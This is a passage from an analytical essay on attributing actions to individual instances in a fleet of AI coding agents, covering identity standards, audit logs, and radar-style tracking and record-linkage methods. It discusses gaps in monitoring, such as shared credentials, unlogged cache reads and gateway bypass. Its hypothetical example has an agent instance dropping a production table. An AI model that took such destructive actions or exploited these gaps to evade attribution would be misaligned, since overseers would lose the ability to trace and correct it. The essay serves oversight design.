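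If each of the 200 instances produces one event a second and each entry takes a kilobyte, the log grows by about 17 gigabytes a day, or 1.6 terabytes over 90 days. That is affordable, but saving the full context behind every action would take far more storage. Most operators will probably keep fingerprints and file versions for everything, and full text only for a shorter period. Records have to be kept long enough for someone to notice the damage. If nobody tries to open a deleted archive for six months, a 90-day log will no longer show which agent deleted it.

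The privacy risk is harder to reduce, because the log connects named employees to what their agents did. *IDs for AI Systems* warns that the times and details of activity can identify a user even when the identifier reveals nothing, and that attackers or governments might obtain the records linking IDs to accounts. Jones advises including only necessary data in tokens and notes that this can mean using a pseudonym for the user. The operator could use pseudonyms and keep the list matching them to real names under separate access controls. Kasselman and colleagues recommend logging a token's identifier or fingerprint instead of the token itself, which might still be usable.

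Long chains also reduce privacy, because they show every receiving service which agents and internal systems handled a request. Prasad and colleagues therefore define six versions of their scheme, including ones that disclose only part of the chain or only the current actor. An outside service that receives a shortened chain has less information to give an investigator later.

People may also trust the records too much. *IDs for AI Systems* says that IDs should probably never be the only evidence in an investigation, because an attacker who misuses someone's ID could get an innocent user accused. In the coding fleet, the engineer whose name appears beside `DROP TABLE` could be wrongly accused in this way.

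### Standards in late 2026

Token exchange has been a finished standard since 2020, but much of the rest is still in draft. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group called WIMSE that is developing SPIFFE's approach into a general standard. In July 2026, according to the IETF's minutes, its drafts on identifiers, credentials and signed requests were in or close to their last round of comments, and SPIFFE had already adopted one of the new credential formats. The group was still revising how it distinguishes a piece of software from one running instance of it, which is the distinction a fleet operator most needs.

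In September, WIMSE replaced the draft by Kasselman and colleagues with its own version. This means the group agreed to work on the proposal, but its members may still disagree about the contents. At the July meeting, one participant objected that the proposal conflated definitions, and another doubted that every agent fits the group's concept of a "workload".

In *Credential Delegation for AI Agents*, Sweeney (2026) raises a more basic objection to reusing existing standards. OAuth is designed for programs that register in advance, which agents created on demand cannot do, and SPIFFE needs an administrator to set up identities. This is a serious problem for a personal agent that contacts services it has never dealt with. It matters much less to the operator of the coding fleet, who is the administrator and can have the launcher register each instance automatically.

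Delegation records are less settled. Besides the proposal by Prasad and colleagues, McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes one consistent way to represent the acting agent across different kinds of token. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, address logs, which they say often capture isolated events without consistently showing who delegated what to whom. All three proposals are drafts, so their details are likely to change.

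NIST (2026), the US federal standards institute, asked for comments on identifying and auditing agents in connection with its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, said that standards are normally much more mature when the institute begins this kind of project, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. NIST received about 650 responses. On October 27, it published ten design principles, including a distinct identity for every agent and a tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. It has not yet published its detailed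 practice guide.

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains common standards for signing in, mainly helps with withdrawing access. Its Shared Signals Framework, which Kasselman and colleagues build on, lets services notify one another of events such as a revoked session. The framework fills a gap in Jones's standard, under which cancelling the original token doesn't automatically cancel the tokens that agents obtained in exchange for it.

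Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the missing pieces that controls for multi-agent systems depend on. They also distinguish systems that one organisation governs completely from systems that cross organisational boundaries. An operator that governs its whole system can choose an identifier format and start using it in every log now. Common standards become essential when an agent's chain of calls enters another company's systems, because that company doesn't have to preserve or even accept the operator's identifiers.

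### Where identity gets lost

An instance's identity can be lost even when it has a valid credential. This often happens at a *proxy*, a program that receives requests and forwards them. Services often check identity while setting up an encrypted connection, but the proxy ends the caller's connection and opens a new one, so the service receives the proxy's identity instead of the caller's. The caller can avoid this by signing each request, as long as the proxy passes on the signature and the service checks it.

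Queues separate a request from its execution. Instance 41 might add a job at 14:00 that a worker program runs at 16:00, after the instance has ended and its token has expired. The worker then uses its own credential, and the log shows only the worker. The job therefore needs to include the original requester and trace, preferably signed, and the worker needs to copy them into its log entry.

The actions that a cache keeps out of the repository's log are mostly reads. If instance 30 fetches the notes file through a shared cache and instance 112 requests it a minute later, the cache can return its stored copy without contacting the repository. The repository's log then contains only instance 30's read. The cache needs its own log, because a record of instance 112's read would be the only evidence connecting that instance to the false note.

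Background scripts can act long after an agent writes them. An instance might schedule a nightly clean-up that runs under the machine's account, and months later the log would list the deletions under that account instead of the instance's. Script 0093 is a milder case, because it ran under the identity of an instance that had no part in writing it. Recording the script's fingerprint solves both problems if the repository still has the script and a trustworthy record of who added it.

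Some agents never use their own identity, because an engineer in a hurry gave them a personal token. NIST warned in August that credential sharing, fixed tokens and overly broad access were bringing back old vulnerabilities, according to Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI*. The operator can forbid borrowed tokens, but a service usually can't detect them because they are valid. Engineers are less likely to lend a token if the agent's own credential is quicker to obtain.

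Older databases and outside services may accept only a fixed account and password. The operator can put a gateway in front of them that checks each instance's identity, records the request and then logs in with the fixed account. Only the gateway's log then shows which instance made each request, and any agent that finds the password can bypass the gateway. Likewise, until the operator cancels the old `fleet-svc` credential, any of the 200 instances can still use it, and the resulting log entries will contain no more information than the one from 14:07:03.

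## Matching unlabelled actions to agents

When the only identifier in a log entry is `fleet-svc`, the operator has to infer from other evidence which instance produced it. Doing this for a whole log means building *tracks*. A track is the series of events that a monitor assigns to one instance, and deciding which event belongs to which track is called *association*.

Business process analysts face the same problem when a log lacks order numbers. *Event-Case Correlation for Process Mining using Probabilistic Optimization* (2022) describes their task as identifying which events belong to the same case. Radar engineers have developed much of the theory, because an echo does not identify the aircraft that reflected it.

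### How multi-target tracking works

A radar station that follows several aircraft receives a new set of echoes every few seconds. Emami, Pardalos and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Learning Methods for Solving Assignment Problems in Multi-Target Tracking*, treat the matching of echoes to aircraft as an assignment problem, like giving jobs to workers. A typical tracker repeats four steps:

1. It predicts where each aircraft will be at the next sweep, from the aircraft's last estimated position and speed.
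2. It discards pairings of aircraft and echo that are practically impossible. Engineers call this *gating*.
3. It scores each remaining pairing by its likelihood, meaning how probable that echo would be if it came from that aircraft.
4. It chooses an assignment of echoes to aircraft and updates its estimate of each aircraft's position and speed.

Suppose the tracker predicts that an aircraft will be 100 km away, with a standard deviation of 2 km. An echo at 103 km is 1.5 standard deviations off, which is unremarkable. An echo at 110 km is 5 standard deviations off, so the tracker discards that pairing. For measurements with several dimensions, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, uses the squared distance

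$$d^2 = (z - \hat z)^\top S^{-1} (z - \hat z)$$

where $z$ is the measurement, $\hat z$ is the prediction and $S$ describes the uncertainty of the difference between them. The tracker keeps a pairing if $d^2$ is below a threshold, which engineers might set so that 95% of correct pairings pass. The other 5% are lost by design.

To score a whole assignment, the tracker multiplies the likelihoods of its pairings. If assignment $a$ gives echo $a(i)$ to aircraft $i$, and $p_{ij}$ is the likelihood of echo $j$ under aircraft $i$, then

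$$P(a \mid \text{echoes}) \propto \prod_i p_{i,a(i)}$$

Dividing each product by the sum of the products for all assignments turns it into a probability. This simple version assumes that every aircraft produces exactly one echo, that all assignments are equally likely beforehand, and that the echoes are independent once we know which aircraft produced each one. Real radars miss aircraft and pick up false echoes. *Domain-Knowledge-Aided Airborne Ground Moving Targets Tracking* (2023) therefore includes a factor for each target that the sensor failed to detect, and Emami and colleagues describe adding a "dummy track" to collect false alarms.

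Scoring whole assignments matters because two aircraft can't share an echo. Say aircraft A has likelihoods of 0.9 for echo 1 and 0.8 for echo 2, while B has 0.85 and 0.1. If the tracker takes the highest likelihood first, it gives echo 1 to A and leaves B with echo 2, for a product of 0.09. The opposite assignment has a product of 0.68.

There are $n!$ ways to match $n$ aircraft to $n$ echoes, which is about 3.6 million for ten and more than $10^{374}$ for 200. The tracker doesn't have to list them all. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the Hungarian algorithm can find the best sum in a number of steps roughly proportional to $n^3$. *A Complete Derivation Of The Association Log-Likelihood Distance For Multi-Object Tracking* (2015) shows how to include false alarms and new targets in the same matrix of scores.

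### From radar to logs

Tracking can work even when the targets look identical. In *Process Query Systems*, Cybenko and Berk (2007) followed several red fish in an aquarium using only the coordinates of the red regions in each video frame. A simple model of how fish swim was enough to tell the fish apart from one another and from bubbles and food, without complicated image recognition.

A software agent has no position and can go from a text file to a database in one step. What continuity it has comes from its task, its context and its unfinished commands. No published work appears to apply tracking filters to instances of AI agents, so the following mapping is an analogy and not a tested method:

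| Radar | Fleet |
| --- | --- |
| aircraft | agent instance |
| echo | unlabelled event |
| position and speed | task, files in use, unfinished commands |
| predicted position | probabilities for the instance's next action |
| gate | a check that the instance could have acted |
| false alarm | an event from some other program that uses the account |

Computer security offers precedents. Jiang and Cybenko, in *Temporal and Spatial Distributed Event Correlation for Network Security*, apply estimation methods to scattered network events, and Schwoegler, Holsopple and colleagues (2011), in *On the application of multiple hypothesis tracking to the cyber domain*, extend a radar method to security alerts. Cybenko and Berk tested their system on a network of more than 1,000 computers, and in government tests it cut the data that administrators had to review by a factor of more than 200. But these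 systems separate attacks, which tend to go through recognisable stages such as scanning and intrusion. Such stages would help less in separating two hundred copies of a coding agent, because the copies all go through the same ones.

The operator of such a fleet has roughly six kinds of cue:

| Cue | Evidence for one instance | When it is nearly useless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | it had a command running at that moment | many instances had commands running |
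| Network address | the request came from its container | the whole fleet shares an address |
| Files touched | it had been editing the same folder | every instance uses the file |
| Task identifier | its ticket number is in a comment or branch name | other agents copied the number |
| Wording | the text repeats a phrase from its instructions | all instances have those instructions |
| Prior messages | another agent had just asked it to do this | the request went to everyone |

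Some of these cues rule out instances that could not have taken the action. In the case of the deleted table, script 0093 entered the repository at 13:52:48, so an instance that had not fetched the code since then could not have run it from the repository. If 60 of the 200 instances had fetched it, and 12 of those had a command running at 14:07:03, these two checks would reduce the suspects from 200 to 12 without any assumptions about the agents' style or habits.

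However, a gate can exclude the right agent if its data is wrong. If the database's clock is three seconds fast, for example, the operator could exclude instance 41, and later evidence could not restore it as a candidate. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes a radar measurement taken at 1.000 seconds that arrives at 1.030 seconds, and warns that treating the arrival time as the measurement time biases the estimate. Logs that pass through queues can have much longer delays. The operator should therefore use the time the command ran and widen the gate by the largest plausible clock error.

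Predicting the next action is harder. *Correlating Unlabeled Events at Runtime* (Helal, 2020) assigns each event to a case as it arrives and gives each case a trust percentage, but its method needs a model of the process and information about how long tasks take. Coding agents follow a fixed process only for some steps, such as fetching the code, running pending scripts and then running tests. Every instance follows that routine, so knowing it helps match actions to instances only if the instances are at different points in it.

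### Two agents and two events

The effect of similarity is easiest to see with just two agents, A and B, and two events, when each agent must have produced one of the events. First, suppose the agents have quite different tasks:

| Distinct agents | Event 1 | Event 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If A produced event 1 and B produced event 2, the product is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. The reverse pairing gives $0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$. The probability of the first pairing is therefore $0.72 / 0.74$, or about 97%.

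Now suppose the agents are near-copies with similar tasks:

| Similar agents | Event 1 | Event 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The products are 0.25 and 0.225, so the first pairing has a probability of only 53%, barely better than chance. An assignment algorithm would choose the same pairing in both cases, so a log that stored only its choice would not show that the second match was much less certain.

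### Committing, averaging or waiting

Trackers have three standard ways to deal with this uncertainty. The simplest is to choose the single most likely assignment, which the lecture notes *Target Tracking Le 5* (Hendeby and Karlsson, 2019) call a hard decision. This is fast and attributes each event to one agent, but the tracker then treats a 53% guess as certain when it makes its next prediction. A wrong guess can cause an *identity switch*, in which the track begins to follow a different agent.

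*Joint probabilistic data association* (JPDA) avoids the hard decision by averaging. For each pairing, it adds up the probabilities of all the assignments that contain the pairing. It then updates each track with a weighted average of the measurements inside the track's gate, as Li (2026), in *State Estimation*, explains. If the similar agents were aircraft with echoes at 101 km and 105 km, the update for A would use a position of

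$$0.53 \times 101 + 0.47 \times 105 \approx 102.9 \text{ km}$$

and the update for B would use about 103.1 km. The averaging has pulled both tracks towards a point where neither echo was, which makes them even harder to separate at the next sweep.

Averaging makes even less sense for agents' tasks, because no instance is 53% fixing invoice tests and 47% tidying the database. But the weights are still useful. The operator can log the event as "A 53%, B 47%" instead of just "A", so that anyone who later counts each instance's destructive commands can include the uncertainty.

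*Multiple hypothesis tracking* (MHT) keeps several possible histories until later events help decide between them. It extends each history as new events arrive and drops those that become too unlikely. Cybenko and Berk give an example with two processes and the events g, k, x, x and j. Only the first process can produce g, only the second can produce k or j, and either can produce x. After the second x, four histories are possible. The second process cannot produce j once it has produced x, so the arrival of j leaves only the history in which both x's came from the first process.

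With agents, later evidence will usually shift the probabilities without proving which history is correct. Suppose the operator keeps both pairings of the similar agents as possible histories, and a later event has a likelihood of 0.8 under the first and 0.1 under the second. The scores become $0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.2$ and $0.225 \times 0.1 = 0.0225$, which raises the probability of the first history from 53% to 90%. If the later event had favoured the second history, the operator could still have switched to it.

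The drawback is the number of histories. Twenty events with two possible agents each can produce about a million combinations, so MHT has to prune them and might discard the correct one. There is also no known fast, exact algorithm for finding the best assignment over several sets of measurements at once. Even so, Emami and colleagues report that methods that use several time steps are usually more accurate and produce fewer identity switches.

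For the deleted table, waiting for later log entries is clearly best, because the investigation starts after the event and those entries already exist. A live monitor that has to suspend an instance within seconds might have to choose one before later entries arrive. It can still save the probabilities of the leading candidates so that an investigator can revisit the choice.

### Matching records without motion

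Often two logs contain different details of the same action, so the operator needs to match records rather than predict anything. The database recorded `DROP TABLE` but not which instance sent it. The software around each model might have recorded that its instance started a command called "run pending scripts", without listing what the scripts sent to the database.

Statisticians call this *record linkage*. Fellegi and Sunter (1969), in *Theory for Record Linkage*, developed its mathematical theory at Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics, for problems such as finding the same person in two files when names are misspelt and addresses change. For each characteristic $k$, such as the surname, they define two probabilities. $m_k$ is the probability of the observed agreement or disagreement if the two records belong to the same person, and $u_k$ is its probability if they do not. The total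 weight of the evidence is

$$w = \sum_k \log_2 \frac{m_k}{u_k}$$

Fellegi and Sunter leave the base of the logarithm open, and base 2 gives the weight in bits. Agreement on a rare surname gets a larger weight than agreement on a common one because it is less likely to be a coincidence. Disagreement gets a negative weight, and in their worked example a missing name gets a weight of zero.

The same calculation can rank the 12 instances that passed the gate. The values here are invented, but an operator could estimate real ones from periods in which the logs had proper labels:

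| Agreement with instance 41's record | $m$ | $u$ | Weight (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| its running command was "run pending scripts" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 4.2 |
| that command started less than a second earlier | 0.90 | 0.10 | 3.2 |
| it had read the shared notes file | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

Together, these agreements are $19 \times 9 = 171$ times as likely if instance 41 sent the command as if it did not. With 12 equally likely candidates, the odds that instance 41 sent it start at 1 to 11 and rise to about 15.5 to 1, a probability of about 94%. The notes file contributes nothing because nearly every instance had read it.

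Fellegi and Sunter allow three decisions: link, non-link and *possible link*, which a human reviews. For given acceptable error rates, their rule minimizes the number of possible links. This is a better model for incident investigation than a tracker that must always choose. If the operator requires 99% confidence before blaming an instance automatically, instance 41 is a possible link, and an engineer can read its transcript to decide.

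The theory also has a form of gating called *blocking*, which means comparing records only within matching groups. Fellegi and Sunter recommend it because two files of 100,000 records each produce 10 billion pairs. For logs, a natural block is a window of a few seconds.

Adding the weights is valid only if the characteristics are independent, both among true matches and among false ones. If a timer makes many instances start "run pending scripts" at 14:07:03, the first two agreements in the table are partly one coincidence counted twice, so 94% is too high.

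### How many events it takes

Information theory gives a rough idea of how much evidence an operator needs. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. Singling out one of 200 equally likely instances takes

$$\log_2 200 \approx 7.6 \text{ bits}$$

If each event supplies an average of 0.1 bit about which instance produced it, the operator needs at least about 76 events, even if the evidence is independent, because some of what a later event reveals will already be known from earlier ones. The number can be far higher when the evidence isn't independent. For example, an instance that retries the same failed command ten times produces ten events but hardly more information than one.

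The rate of 0.1 bit is only an illustration, and the true rate depends on how much the instances differ. Suppose two agents are equally likely at the start, and a cue appears in 90% of one agent's events and 20% of the other's. Each event then supplies about 0.4 bits, so three events could be enough to tell the two apart. If the cue instead appears in 50% of one agent's events and 45% of the other's, each event supplies only about 0.002 bits, and telling just these two apart would take at least 550 events.

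This calculation is also partly circular. The operator can pool 76 events only if they already know that one instance produced them all, which is part of what association is supposed to find out. Sometimes the log can show which events belong together. Databases commonly number each connection, and if every instance opens its own connections, all the commands on one connection came from the same instance. But if the deletion were the only event on its connection, it would supply just 0.1 bit at the assumed rate, leaving as much uncertainty as 187 equally likely instances.

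A gate that reduces 200 suspects to 12 supplies about 4.1 bits, as much as 41 of the weak events, which is why gates are so valuable. A single trustworthy label supplies all 7.6 bits needed to identify the agent.

### Recognising a model is not recognising an instance

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 identify agents by their behaviour, often very accurately. Almost all identify the model, the product or the *harness* (the software around the model).

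In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolls, keypresses and pauses of browser agents that ran on 14 different models. Their classifier identified the most distinctive model with an F1 score of 96%. The timing of actions was the strongest signal. Random delays made the classifier less accurate, but training it on delayed examples restored most of its accuracy, because it could use which actions the agents took as well as their timing.

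Such evidence accumulated slowly in their tests on shorter records, where the average F1 score was 0.27 after 10 events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. The task was to pick one of 14 models, which takes 3.8 bits of information, about half as much as picking one of 200 instances. The models also differed in size, training and developer, so copies of one model would presumably take much longer to separate.

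The fingerprint depended on the harness as well as the model. A classifier trained on agents in one harness did little better than chance on the same models in another, although training on both harnesses brought the average F1 score back to between 0.74 and 0.81.

In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services to identify AI agents that attack computer systems. An agent could use these services only by doing something revealing, such as writing a change record before it received a password. The method correctly identified which of 15 models an agent used in 90% to 92% of cases, and which of four harnesses in 92%. Agents told to give a false model name could still be identified from their writing.

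Pasquini and colleagues also define how revealing a type of interaction $g$ is:

$$\delta(g) = \mathbb{E}_{c \neq c'}\big[\mathrm{TV}\big(g(c), g(c')\big)\big]$$

Here $c$ and $c'$ are two different combinations of model and harness, $g(c)$ is the distribution of what $c$ enters, and TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. For a cue that is either present or absent, TV is the difference between its two frequencies. With two equally likely candidates, the best guess from one event is right with probability $(1 + \mathrm{TV})/2$. This is 85% for the cue with frequencies of 90% and 20%, and 52.5% for the one with 50% and 45%.

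A fleet operator could apply the same measure to instances and record events that score highly. `DROP TABLE billing_history` is almost no help in identifying its sender, because every instance that ran the script would have sent the same text. If the database gateway had required a sentence explaining each destructive command, instance 41 might have mentioned the invoice tests. Such explanations could help with an old system that can't accept separate credentials, though an instance could copy its explanation from another agent.

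Other experiments identify models or agents from different traces. *AgentTrace* (2026) identifies models by how they recover when tool calls fail on deliberately ambiguous text, and can distinguish variants within one model family. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) recognises agent applications from their network traffic with an average F1 score of 0.82. Pasquini and colleagues describe an earlier system that identified the correct family among seven models in 98% of sessions, using only the shell commands that agents ran on a decoy machine.

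Like Ghaleb's system for recognising products, any of these classifiers would give all 200 coding agents the same label. Such a classifier could still help if the fleet used several models, or if an outsider had stolen the `fleet-svc` password and was using a different model. The second use is less reliable because the classifier may not have been trained to recognise the outsider's model. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether their classifier could flag unfamiliar models. It scored above 0.60 for most of them, where 0.5 is guessing, but for one model it scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks, even though that model was among the easiest to recognise when the classifier had been trained on it.

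No published experiment appears to test whether a classifier can pick out one instance among many copies of the same model with the same instructions. The *identifiability* score in *Agent Identity Evals* measures how similarly instances describe themselves, which is close to the opposite. The test starts an agent many times from one prompt, asks each instance to describe itself, and calculates the largest share of answers that match a single reference description. A high score is good for a product that should behave consistently, but it means the self-descriptions would give an investigator little help in telling instances apart.

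The most promising differences between copies come from their histories. *AgentTell* (2026) compares browser-agent sessions that begin with a step on another page with "cold" sessions that go straight to the page where the agent has to make a choice. An operator could look for similar traces of earlier work, such as a file name that an instance keeps using from its last task. These traces will be weakest in a fleet like the one in the example, where the instances share notes and code.

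*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which is about finding unauthorised agents on company computers, concludes that behaviour alone is not enough and should be combined with evidence of identity. The same approach suits a fleet with incomplete labels. If the repository records separate identities but the database records only `fleet-svc`, the operator can start each track from the labelled repository events and use behaviour only to assign the database events between them to tracks. A labelled entry showing that instance 41 fetched script 0093 at 14:06:58 would be stronger evidence than any analysis of how the instance writes.

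## Which assumptions of multi-target tracking fail

Radar engineers developed these methods for aircraft, and the mathematical assumptions suit aircraft much better than agents. *Extended Object Tracking* (Granström, Baum and Reuter, 2016) traces three of these assumptions to the surveillance of distant aircraft: the targets move independently, each one is a point, and each produces at most one measurement per sweep. *An Overview of Multi-Object Estimation via Labeled Random Finite Set* (Vo, Vo and colleagues, 2024) describes the fuller model in common use, which also assumes that targets appear and disappear independently and keep one identity for life, and that missed detections and false alarms happen by chance.

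A fleet of agents violates all of these assumptions to some degree. The tracker still produces an answer and a probability, but the probability is wrong. The tracking literature has fixes for most of these failures, but we can only infer from their design how well they would work on agents.

### Agents influence one another

A standard tracker predicts each target from that target's own past. This is reasonable for two airliners, but 200 coding agents share instructions, a notes file and a codebase, so one sentence in that shared text can change what many of them do next.

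Even a very weak influence matters when there are many agents. Suppose each of 1,000 agent runs has a 1% chance of an incident, such as a destructive command. The expected number of incidents is 10. If the runs are independent, the standard deviation is 3.1. Now suppose the correlation between any two runs is 0.01, which means that an incident in one run raises the chance of an incident in any other from 1% to just under 2%. The expected number is still 10, but there are almost half a million pairs of runs, and each pair adds a little to the variance. With $n$ runs, incident probability $p$ and correlation $\rho$:

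$$\mathrm{Var} = np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho] = 9.9 \times 10.99 \approx 108.8$$

The standard deviation is therefore 10.4, more than three times as large. The 1,000 runs estimate the incident rate only about as precisely as 91 independent runs would.

An operator who assumed independence might set an alarm at 20 incidents, expecting only about 0.3% of batches to reach that number by chance. The true false-alarm rate depends on the source of the correlation. If each batch has its own incident rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a common choice for a probability that varies) with the same mean and correlation, about 15% of batches will have 20 or more incidents. About 9% will have none, compared with 1 in 23,000 under independence, so a batch without incidents is poor evidence that the agents have improved.

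The correlation between two copies' errors can also be far higher than 0.01. The error rates that Beaumaster and Schrater measured for copies of Claude Opus 5.5 imply a value of roughly 0.8, although it should be lower in a fleet with varied tasks.

The same dependence causes errors in matching. Suppose the forty attempts to recreate the billing table came from forty different instances. A tracker that predicts each instance's actions from its own past would give a low probability to a database command from an instance that had been editing invoices. It could easily attribute most of the forty attempts to the few instances that were already working on the database.

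Trackers make a similar mistake with ants. *MCMC-Based Particle Filtering for Tracking a Variable Number of Interacting Targets* (Khan, Balch and Dellaert, 2005) tracked 20 ants through 10,400 frames of video. The ants looked alike, and after touching one another they often walked off sideways or backwards. When each ant had its own particle filter, which represents an ant's possible positions by many weighted guesses, the filters of neighbouring ants tended to switch to the ant that best matched the expected appearance, so several tracks followed one ant.

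Khan, Balch and Dellaert fixed much of this by multiplying the usual predictions by a factor for each pair of nearby ants:

$$P(X_t \mid X_{t-1}) \propto \prod_i P(X_{i,t} \mid X_{i,t-1}) \prod_{(i,j)\in E} \psi(X_{i,t}, X_{j,t})$$

$X_{i,t}$ is the position and direction of ant $i$ at time $t$, and $E$ is the set of pairs close enough to interact. The factor $\psi$ gets smaller the more the two ants overlap in the image. It encodes only that two ants rarely occupy the same place. With 2,000 samples in total, adding this factor reduced tracking failures from 67 to 26. In a later re-test, *Multiple target tracking with interaction using an MCMC MRF Particle Filter* (2021) reports that giving the independent filters more particles hardly helped, because most of their errors came from interactions, which those filters do not model.

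Such a factor is harder to write for agents because many of them can edit the same file, whereas two ants can't stand in the same spot. The tracker can still rule out some combinations, such as two instances working on the same ticket when the task system gives each ticket to only one instance. But most influence makes agents that read the same note behave more alike.

Ants also interact only with their neighbours, which keeps $E$ small. A notes file shared by all 200 instances makes every instance a neighbour of every other, which gives 19,900 pairs. Another way to reduce computation, described by Vo and colleagues, is to split the targets into groups and process each group separately. This loses little information when the groups are nearly independent, but the shared notes file connects all the groups.

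Including the notes file in the model is probably better. The tracker can then adjust each instance's prediction for the version of the file that instance has read, and the remaining errors may be close to independent. This requires a log of reads as well as writes.

### Similar agents have merged or swapped tracks

A tracker can follow targets that look the same, as with the identical red fish, but only if its predictions for them differ. Fish and aircraft usually differ in position, but two coding agents that are both running the pending scripts before a test may not differ in anything the tracker can observe.

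Joint probabilistic data association, the method that averages over possible assignments, then produces *coalescence*, in which two tracks merge. Kropfreiter, Meyer and colleagues (2023), in *Track Coalescence and Repulsion in Multitarget Tracking*, point out an often overlooked property of the method. If its predictions for targets $j$ and $j'$ are identical before a measurement, its estimates are identical afterwards:

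$$f(x_j \mid z_{1:k-1}) = f(x_{j'} \mid z_{1:k-1}) \;\Rightarrow\; \tilde f(x_j \mid z_{1:k}) = \tilde f(x_{j'} \mid z_{1:k})$$

Here $z_{1:k}$ means all measurements up to time $k$. Suppose the tracker's predictions for instances 41 and 42 become identical at 14:06. The tracker will give each instance a 50% share of every event that either might have produced and update both tracks in the same way, so its predictions for the next event will also be identical. No number of additional unlabelled events can break the tie.

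In practice, targets usually differ in some small way that a tracker can use. *Marginal multi-Bernoulli filters* (2012) describes tests with up to 20 targets at effectively the same position and velocity. Coalescence, the merging of tracks, was worst when the targets were completely indistinguishable, and a discernible difference in velocity reduced it. But according to *Probabilistic Data Association-Feedback Particle Filter for Multiple Target Tracking Applications* (2014), tracks in a standard particle filter can stay merged after the targets have moved apart.

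Multiple hypothesis tracking has the opposite problem, called *repulsion*. Kropfreiter and colleagues explain it with two stationary targets a distance $d$ apart. Each gives one measurement, with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. The tracker assigns the higher measurement to the higher target. This is wrong whenever the errors reverse the order, and every such mistake pushes the estimates apart. The average estimated distance is

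$$d + 2\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,e^{-d^2/4} - d\,Q\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\right)\right]$$

where $Q(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $a$. If the targets are 1 unit apart, the order reverses 24% of the time and the average estimate is 1.4 units. Even if they are in exactly the same place, the tracker puts them 1.13 units apart on average.

The equivalent in a fleet would be false specialisation. Suppose instances 41 and 42 both run tests and edit the database. A tracker might assign all the tests to one and all the database edits to the other. Both tracks would look coherent, so an investigator could easily find them convincing. Repulsion also leads to identity switches. When two targets cross, their estimated tracks tend to "bounce" off each other, and each continues with the wrong target.

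In *Track Coalescence and Repulsion* (2021), Kropfreiter and colleagues recommend *belief propagation*, which approximates the averaging by passing probabilities back and forth between targets and measurements. In four simulated scenarios, it showed no repulsion and much less coalescence. They report that it also scales to many targets, whereas adding up all the joint assignments becomes infeasible beyond seven targets. Older remedies include a special way of pruning hypotheses, but they consider these unsuitable for large numbers of targets that appear and disappear.

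Some methods avoid merged tracks by estimating a set of positions without identifying which target is at each one. Such a method would work for an operator who only needs to know that two agents are working on the database, but not for an investigator who needs to know which of them deleted the table.

Labels can also get mixed up inside the filter. *A track-before-detect labelled multi-Bernoulli particle filter with label switching* (2016) examines targets that stay close together for a long time and then separate. It adds a step that can exchange labels between targets but adds no new evidence about which target is which. The resulting filters perform best, especially after targets have been close together for a long time.

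How much attribution is lost depends on what happens before and after the ambiguous period. If instance 41 was fixing invoices beforehand and an instance is fixing the same invoices afterwards, the tracker can link the two stretches of activity. Only the events in between stay ambiguous, including the command at 14:07:03.

### Events and agents do not pair off

Emami and colleagues' main assumption is that each object produces at most one measurement per scan. Their constraints also prevent the tracker from assigning one measurement to two tracks. Agents violate both the assumption and the constraint, and some events are not caused by any running agent.

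#### One agent, many events

A log has no sweeps, so the operator has to choose what counts as a scan. If a scan is a ten-second window, an instance running a script can produce a hundred events in one scan. A tracker that allows each instance only one event per scan has to assign the other 99 to other instances or label them false alarms.

The operator could instead treat every log line as its own scan. The rule then holds automatically, but it no longer helps the tracker attribute events. In the earlier example of two agents with different tasks, the likelihoods for event 1 alone gave an 82% probability that agent A produced it. Knowing that each agent had produced exactly one of the two events raised this to 97%, and the tracker loses that information when each event is its own scan.

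*Extended-target* models are a better solution. Granström and colleagues distinguish them from point-target models by the resolution of the sensor. A distant car appears as one dot on a radar, but a laser scanner near the car gets many reflections from the car's sides. An extended-target model treats the number of reflections as random, often with a Poisson distribution, and estimates the car's shape along with its movement. For an agent, the "shape" might be the set of files and services it uses within a few seconds.

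Such a model has more unknowns. *Unifying Tree-Reweighted Belief Propagation and Mean Field for Tracking Extended Targets* (2024) notes that a target's shape and average number of measurements are usually unknown. The average is particularly unstable for agents, since an instance may log nothing for ten minutes while it waits for tests to finish and then produce hundreds of events.

The number of possible assignments also grows rapidly with the number of events. In principle, the tracker has to consider every way of dividing the events into groups and assigning those groups to targets. Ten events can be divided into groups in 115,975 ways, and twenty in about 52 trillion. *Scalable Detection and Tracking of Geometric Extended Objects* (2021) points out that the possibilities grow combinatorially with the number of measurements even for a single object. Both papers therefore propose approximations.

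This is much easier when logs number each connection or process, because the events are then already grouped. With those groups, an extended-target model should work well for bursts of activity.

One action can also leave entries in several places, such as the repository, the database and a network log. The radar equivalent is a signal that reaches the sensor by several paths. Granström and colleagues put this in a separate category because the measurements aren't clustered around the object. Record linkage is the natural method to match the log entries.

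#### One event, several agents

Two aircraft flying close together may produce a single echo. The standard model does not cover such *merged measurements*, as Vo and colleagues acknowledge, so the tracker needs a model in which one echo can come from several targets.

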